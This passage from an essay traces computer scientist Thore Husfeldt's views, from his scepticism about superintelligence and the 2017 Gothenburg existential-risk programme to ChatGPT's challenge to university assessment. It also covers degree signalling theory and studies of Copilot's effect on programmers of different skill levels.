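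He has explored such cases on his podcast. In 2017 he talked to the AI researcher Toby Walsh about how to allocate donated kidneys fairly, according to the IT University of Copenhagen. In 2018 he talked to Claire Mathieu, who had helped to redesign college admissions in France. According to IT University of Copenhagen's *Cast IT (video)*, nearly a million students apply for places on more than ten thousand French programmes, and the procedure builds on a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962.

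In the textbook version of the method, every student applies to their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the others. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, and a programme can drop someone it has kept if a higher-ranked student applies. This continues until there are no more rejections. In the result, no student and programme would both prefer each other to what they have. Students also can't gain by misreporting their preferences. But the method doesn't determine how a programme should rank its applicants, for example by grades or by need. People have to choose the values behind the ranking, and Mathieu described social, political and legal demands that are often ill-defined and in conflict.

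The rule that makes honesty the best policy for students is an example of mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome. Husfeldt suggests using mechanism design and game theory to study what incentives a superintelligence would need. Another podcast guest, Tim Roughgarden, works on the "price of anarchy", which measures how much a system loses because everyone acts selfishly. Suppose drivers can choose between a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow one that takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If they split evenly between the roads, the average would be 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Rival AI developers may also end up worse off because each acts selfishly, though with much more to lose.

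Husfeldt also recommends program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. He is right that this can be very hard even for short programs. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, but proving that the search never ends would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742.

However, he misstates Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem when he writes that it shows formal systems cannot reason about the behaviour of formal systems. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list, there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor refute. Formal systems can still prove a great deal about one another. Alan Turing's theorem of 1936 is more relevant to programs. It states that no algorithm can decide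 for every program whether that program will eventually stop.

To see why, suppose that a program $H$ could decide this. Someone could then write a program $D$ that reads the text of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program stops when given its own text. $D$ runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. If $D$ receives its own text, it stops exactly when $H$ answers that it doesn't, so $H$ is wrong about $D$. In 1953 Henry Rice showed that the same limit applies to every question about what programs compute, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

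No general method can therefore decide what every program does, but people can still verify particular programs. Yves Bertot, a guest on the podcast in 2018, and his team verified a computation of the millionth decimal digit of pi, which is 1. They proved the mathematics behind the formula and the correctness of the program's arithmetic. The makers of a superintelligence could likewise limit themselves to programs they can verify. But verification requires an exact statement of what the program should do. Such a statement is easy to write for a digit of pi, but nobody has one for "do what people want".

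### The Gothenburg programme of 2017

In 2015 Husfeldt wasn't sure that superintelligence would become a legitimate subject in any of these fields. He thought that might depend on the social life of the research communities and on outside funding. He kept discussing superintelligence with Häggström, including in Cast IT's *Olle Häggström* (2017), recorded on 8 May. That autumn Häggström hosted a guest programme at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg called Existential risk to humanity.

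The programme ran from 1 September to 31 October 2017. *Guest editorial* (Häggström and Rhodes, 2019) names Anders Sandberg as its scientific leader and Häggström as chief local organiser. Before it began, Chalmers University of Technology's *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity* announced that more than thirty researchers would each spend at least a week there. The plans included an exercise in responding to a collapse in world food production. In *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published*, Häggström (2019) recalls daily seminars that tended to go on for hours. A Swedish radio journalist was surprised at how happy the participants seemed, given that they were discussing human extinction.

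Husfeldt spoke at the public workshop on 7 and 8 September, for which the organisers expected about 80 participants. Sandberg (2017) lists Husfeldt's talk as "Plausibility and utility of apocalyptic AI scenarios", followed by two more talks on AI, by Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong.

Sandberg mentions another of the programme's themes that bears on Husfeldt's question about values, the difficulty of inferring people's values from their behaviour. Armstrong gave a talk on this problem, which arises because the same behaviour can fit many different values. If an alcoholic buys a bottle, a machine that saw only the purchase couldn't tell whether the person values drinking, or values sobriety and failed to act on it.

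Ten papers from the programme appeared in the journal *Foresight* in 2019. Husfeldt wrote none of them, but Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg share some of his scepticism in theirs. They distinguish intelligence from a more general notion they call techne and argue that a very rapid machine takeover is implausible.

### From aims to ethical considerations

In 2015 general AI was the field's most hopeful long-term prospect, so researchers could list it among the aims of a project. Husfeldt ended his essay by predicting that if Bostrom's book persuaded the public that general AI was a threat, researchers would have to move it to the section on ethical considerations, next to animal experiments and dangerous viruses. He expected these largely political demands to give researchers another reason to study the control problem.

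He returned to the idea in his interview with Arildsen, asking whether a funder should accept or reject an application for a project that might be a first step towards general AI. He also imagined that AI researchers might have to explain their safety precautions, as infectious disease researchers do.

This has partly come true. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme since 2021, asks applicants ethical questions about AI, such as whether a system could discriminate against people or be part of a weapon. But these questions are mostly about more immediate harms than those from superintelligence. OpenAI's charter still commits the company to trying to build general AI, and companies that pay for their own research don't need a grant committee's approval.

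Husfeldt told Arildsen that he worried less about machines with values different from ours than about people whose values he doesn't share using AI as a weapon, and about AI allowing surveillance that East Germany's rulers could only have dreamed of. He said that if someone monitors everything we do, we have in a way become robots ourselves. In his example of such surveillance, a man drinks three large beers in an hour and then gets into his car. Data from his credit card, phone and car lock could in principle be enough to stop him before he drives. Husfeldt thinks this kind of surveillance is difficult to oppose because it is hard to argue that the man's privacy matters more than the lives of the schoolchildren he might run over.

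## Language models and the purpose of a university

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Husfeldt had doubted in 2015 that machine learning would lead to intelligence, but he quickly took ChatGPT seriously as a problem for universities. In 2023 he was deputy head of his department, responsible for education, and ChatGPT could already write much of what students handed in.

### From a staff meeting to parliament

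Husfeldt and his colleague Stefan Heinrich presented their thoughts on ChatGPT at a computer science department meeting on 17 January 2023, according to *ChatGPT* (2023), a newsletter by the IT University of Copenhagen's dean of education, Pernille Rydén. The university planned two more sessions with Husfeldt in March. Rydén wrote that it would not ban chatbots at every exam. Under the existing rules, though, a student who let a chatbot answer an assignment was cheating, just as if another person had written it.

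On 2 April the legal scholar John Danaher released his podcast conversation with Husfeldt, subtitled "Higher Education's Jurassic Park Moment?". Ten days later Husfeldt spoke at a conference in Copenhagen held by lex.dk, Denmark's national encyclopedia. More than 300 people attended and over 14,000 watched at least part of it on YouTube, according to a letter from Mølgaard (2023) to the Danish parliament's digitalisation committee. Enclosed with the letter was lex.dk's white paper on the conference, *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023), which contains a two-page account of Husfeldt's talk. The editors wrote the account, so most of the wording is theirs. EUNIS, an association for IT in European universities, also lists Husfeldt as a speaker at its 2023 conference for rectors.

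The conference's main recommendations included regulating AI, on the grounds that society would never allow a new medicine without approving it first. Husfeldt's own recommendations covered only teaching and exams. His remarks in the talk and the podcast were about education and work, and they don't show whether he has changed his mind about superintelligence.

### What ChatGPT automates

Husfeldt's central claim in Copenhagen was that language models replace intellectual work that earlier information technology left to people. Libraries, encyclopedias, Google and Wikipedia give everyone access to knowledge, but someone still has to read it, select from it and put it together. A language model gathers material, condenses it and presents a synthesis, and it meets the usual academic demands for flawless presentation, conformity, reflection, analysis, creativity and wit. Much of higher education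 had regarded these abilities as its core.

He was not sure that easy access to information had made people more knowledgeable. Perhaps they have only become more casual about learning things, since "one can just google it", even though many believe they know much more than they did before the internet. He thought knowledge had lost status while having opinions had gained it. Yet people need background knowledge to find their way through everything online. He said the choice now is whether we as a species want to know more or to leave reflection and analysis to ChatGPT.

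At the conference, the philosopher Vincent Hendricks credited ChatGPT with less ability than Husfeldt did. He divided knowledge into theory and skill, and argued that ChatGPT could compete with people only on theory. Husfeldt's view has held up better, at least for exams. Chatbots failed exam assignments a few years ago but can now produce answers worthy of top grades, according to *Exams and AI*, an article in Aarhus University's newspaper Omnibus.

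His claim is about what the model produces and doesn't require the model to understand anything. A teacher who sees only the finished essay can't mark the thinking that was supposed to go into it.

### Five purposes of higher education

Whether this matters depends on what a university is for. Husfeldt outlined four models of a university's purpose in the podcast, according to Philosophical Disquisitions, while the account of his Copenhagen talk lists five purposes. He regarded all five as equally valid and said they coexist. The summary doesn't describe how language models affect each purpose, but the effects are clearly very different.

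The first purpose, which he called central, is enlightenment. People are born imperfect, and education should form them into something better. A student can't get this benefit from an essay a chatbot wrote, however good it is. The historian Benjamin Breen, whom Willison (2025) quotes, worries that language models make effort optional when effort was the point. He thinks students who have never searched a library in vain for hours "don't know what a library is even for". Hendricks has kept the effort compulsory in his logic course, where students work with pencil and paper and he uses chalk. But a language model can also help someone who wants to learn. Rose Luckin of University College London told the same conference that AI tutors could adapt their guidance to each pupil, which few teachers with a full class have time to do.

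The second purpose is economic, to teach students skills that other people need. Language models make some of these skills less valuable, because an employer who wants a competent summary can get one without hiring a graduate. Other skills may become more valuable, such as noticing errors in a summary.

The third is status, which includes building an influential network. Husfeldt illustrated this with the advice not to marry for money but to surround yourself with wealthy people and marry for love. Chatbots hardly interfere with this, as long as the university still attracts the same people.

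The fourth purpose belongs to what economists call the experience economy, in which people pay for experiences as well as goods. On this view, university is a project of self-realisation. A chatbot may improve the experience for students who enjoy the social life more than the coursework, but would spoil it for those who came for the satisfaction of working something out.

The fifth is political. Governments use education for other aims, such as moving jobs out of the big cities. A new campus brings jobs to a small town even if language models write the students' essays, at least as long as students keep enrolling.

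Language models therefore threaten the first two purposes far more than the others. This may explain why people at the same university disagree about how serious the problem is. A student who came for the network loses little by letting ChatGPT write an essay, but a teacher who believes in enlightenment sees no reason to set an essay that the student doesn't write.

### Why the essay stops working as a signal

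Husfeldt and Danaher spent much of the podcast on the signalling theory of higher education, which holds that a degree is valuable partly because it shows employers that the graduate was already capable, whether or not the courses taught anything useful. The economist Michael Spence published the standard model in 1973.

Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart at a job interview. Each unit of education costs the able worker $a$ and the less able worker $b$, in effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y$ units of education and 1 to everyone else. It is worth getting the education if the raise of 1 exceeds the cost. The able worker therefore gets it if $ay < 1$, and the less able worker stays away if $by > 1$. Both conditions hold when

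$$\frac{1}{b} < y < \frac{1}{a}.$$

If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, even if the education teaches nothing. But if $a$ and $b$ are equal, no requirement can separate them, because either both groups find it worth meeting or neither does.

Chatbots push essays towards this second case. Husfeldt pointed out that a 30-page essay took time, intelligence and social skills before November 2022, whereas ChatGPT could produce one in seconds. The blogger franciscormendes (2026), in *Signaling, Skills, and Intellectual Health in the Age of AI*, argues that many courses now take students of high and low ability the same effort. He adds that learning the material is probably still easier for able students. A degree could therefore remain a good signal if universities tested what students had learned.

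In the model, making essays easier to write isn't enough to ruin the signal. If a chatbot cut the effort tenfold for everyone, but able students still needed half as much effort as the others, the range would move from 1–2 units to 10–20. Universities could restore the signal by demanding ten times as much writing, but teachers would then have ten times as much to read.

### Assessing the student and not the chatbot

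Husfeldt proposed two tests for any form of assessment. It must be valid, meaning that it measures the learner and not the learner's chatbot. It must also be sustainable, meaning that marking the work takes far fewer resources than producing it. The second test resembles the requirement that solutions to NP problems be quick to check.

The take-home essay used to pass both tests well enough. A student might spend 100 hours on a long essay that a teacher could mark in one. With ChatGPT the student needs only seconds and the teacher still needs an hour, so the essay fails the second test as well as the first. Teachers could let a language model do the marking, but that would only reduce the effort of grading the chatbot's work.

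The obvious alternatives also have drawbacks. A supervised written exam without internet access is valid, and four hours of writing may take half an hour to mark, but it can't test whether someone can work on a problem for weeks. An oral exam makes it very hard to rely on a chatbot, but the examiner has to be there for all of it. If two examiners question a student for twenty minutes, that takes forty minutes of staff time. An oral exam passes the second test only if the student's weeks of preparation count as part of the work.

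Husfeldt complained that universities judged only the output, which students often produced without supervision or controlled conditions. He concluded that this tradition was no longer tenable. Rydén had described the same difficulty in February 2023, writing that it was nearly impossible to keep students from using ChatGPT while preparing. Banning ChatGPT doesn't make an unsupervised exam valid, because the teacher can't tell who followed the rule.

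Universities are still working on this. Omnibus reports that Carsten Bergenholtz, an associate professor at Aarhus, now advises against classic take-home exams. In Norway, the minister for higher education asked a government committee for early advice on exams and grading, which it delivered in December 2025 (Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget, *Foreløpige vurderinger*, 2025). The committee finished its main report in November 2026, according to Bergflødt's *Kritisk å få opp KI-kompetansen blant ansatte i universitetene* (2026). Husfeldt's university is developing and testing new forms of teaching and exams with the University of Southern Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is funding the project with five million kroner, according to the IT University of Copenhagen's *Fem millioner kroner til nyt forskningsprojekt* (2026).

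He also recommended that education make strict demands on knowledge, ability, understanding and analysis. He expected some institutions to raise their demands and others to be tempted by chatbots, which are readily available and make students' results look more equal.

### Strong and weak programmers

Husfeldt had an economic reason for wanting higher demands. He told the conference that AI would multiply people's strength at work. Software companies, for example, had always needed both very good programmers and some less good ones. GitHub Copilot, which uses AI to write routine code, makes a good programmer much more productive, but a less good programmer who uses it never becomes better than Copilot itself. In the long run, he said, the technology would make the best even better and the less skilled redundant.

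A programmer well below Copilot's level could improve a great deal just by accepting its suggestions, even if they can't surpass it. They might even improve by a larger percentage than a strong programmer and still lose their job, because the company could get the same work from anyone else using Copilot.

The best direct test of who gains is *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It analysed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave randomly selected developers access to Copilot, the tool Husfeldt named. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, though with a wide margin of error. Recent hires increased their output by 27 to 39%, compared with 8 to 13% for developers who had been there longer. If new employees are on average the weaker ones, this is the opposite of what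 Husfeldt predicted. But the study counted finished pieces of code, which is a poor measure of their quality.

Customer service shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. Agents who had used the assistant also kept some of their improvement during outages, so they had apparently learned from it. This counts against the word "never" in Husfeldt's claim, since a weak worker who learns from a tool may eventually do better than it.

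Other evidence supports his view. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the public work of about 160,000 developers on the website GitHub. They estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6%, with experienced developers getting the benefit and those early in their careers seeing no significant gain. The study was observational, so developers who chose to use AI may have differed in other ways, but it covers far more kinds of programming than the work of three companies.

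Even experts don't always work faster with AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR reported in February 2026 that newer tools probably did speed developers up, but it considered its new data unreliable, partly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

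Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. There was no similar fall among older developers. This fits Husfeldt's prediction that weaker programmers will become redundant, but young developers aren't necessarily weak ones, and higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may also have reduced recruitment.

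Husfeldt was probably wrong about who would gain most from the Copilot of 2023, at least in the short run. His warning about redundancy has held up better, because it depends on how good the tool is. Copilot then mostly completed a few lines at a time, but leading systems now finish many day-long tasks, so a programmer who was comfortably better than the tool in 2023 may not be today.
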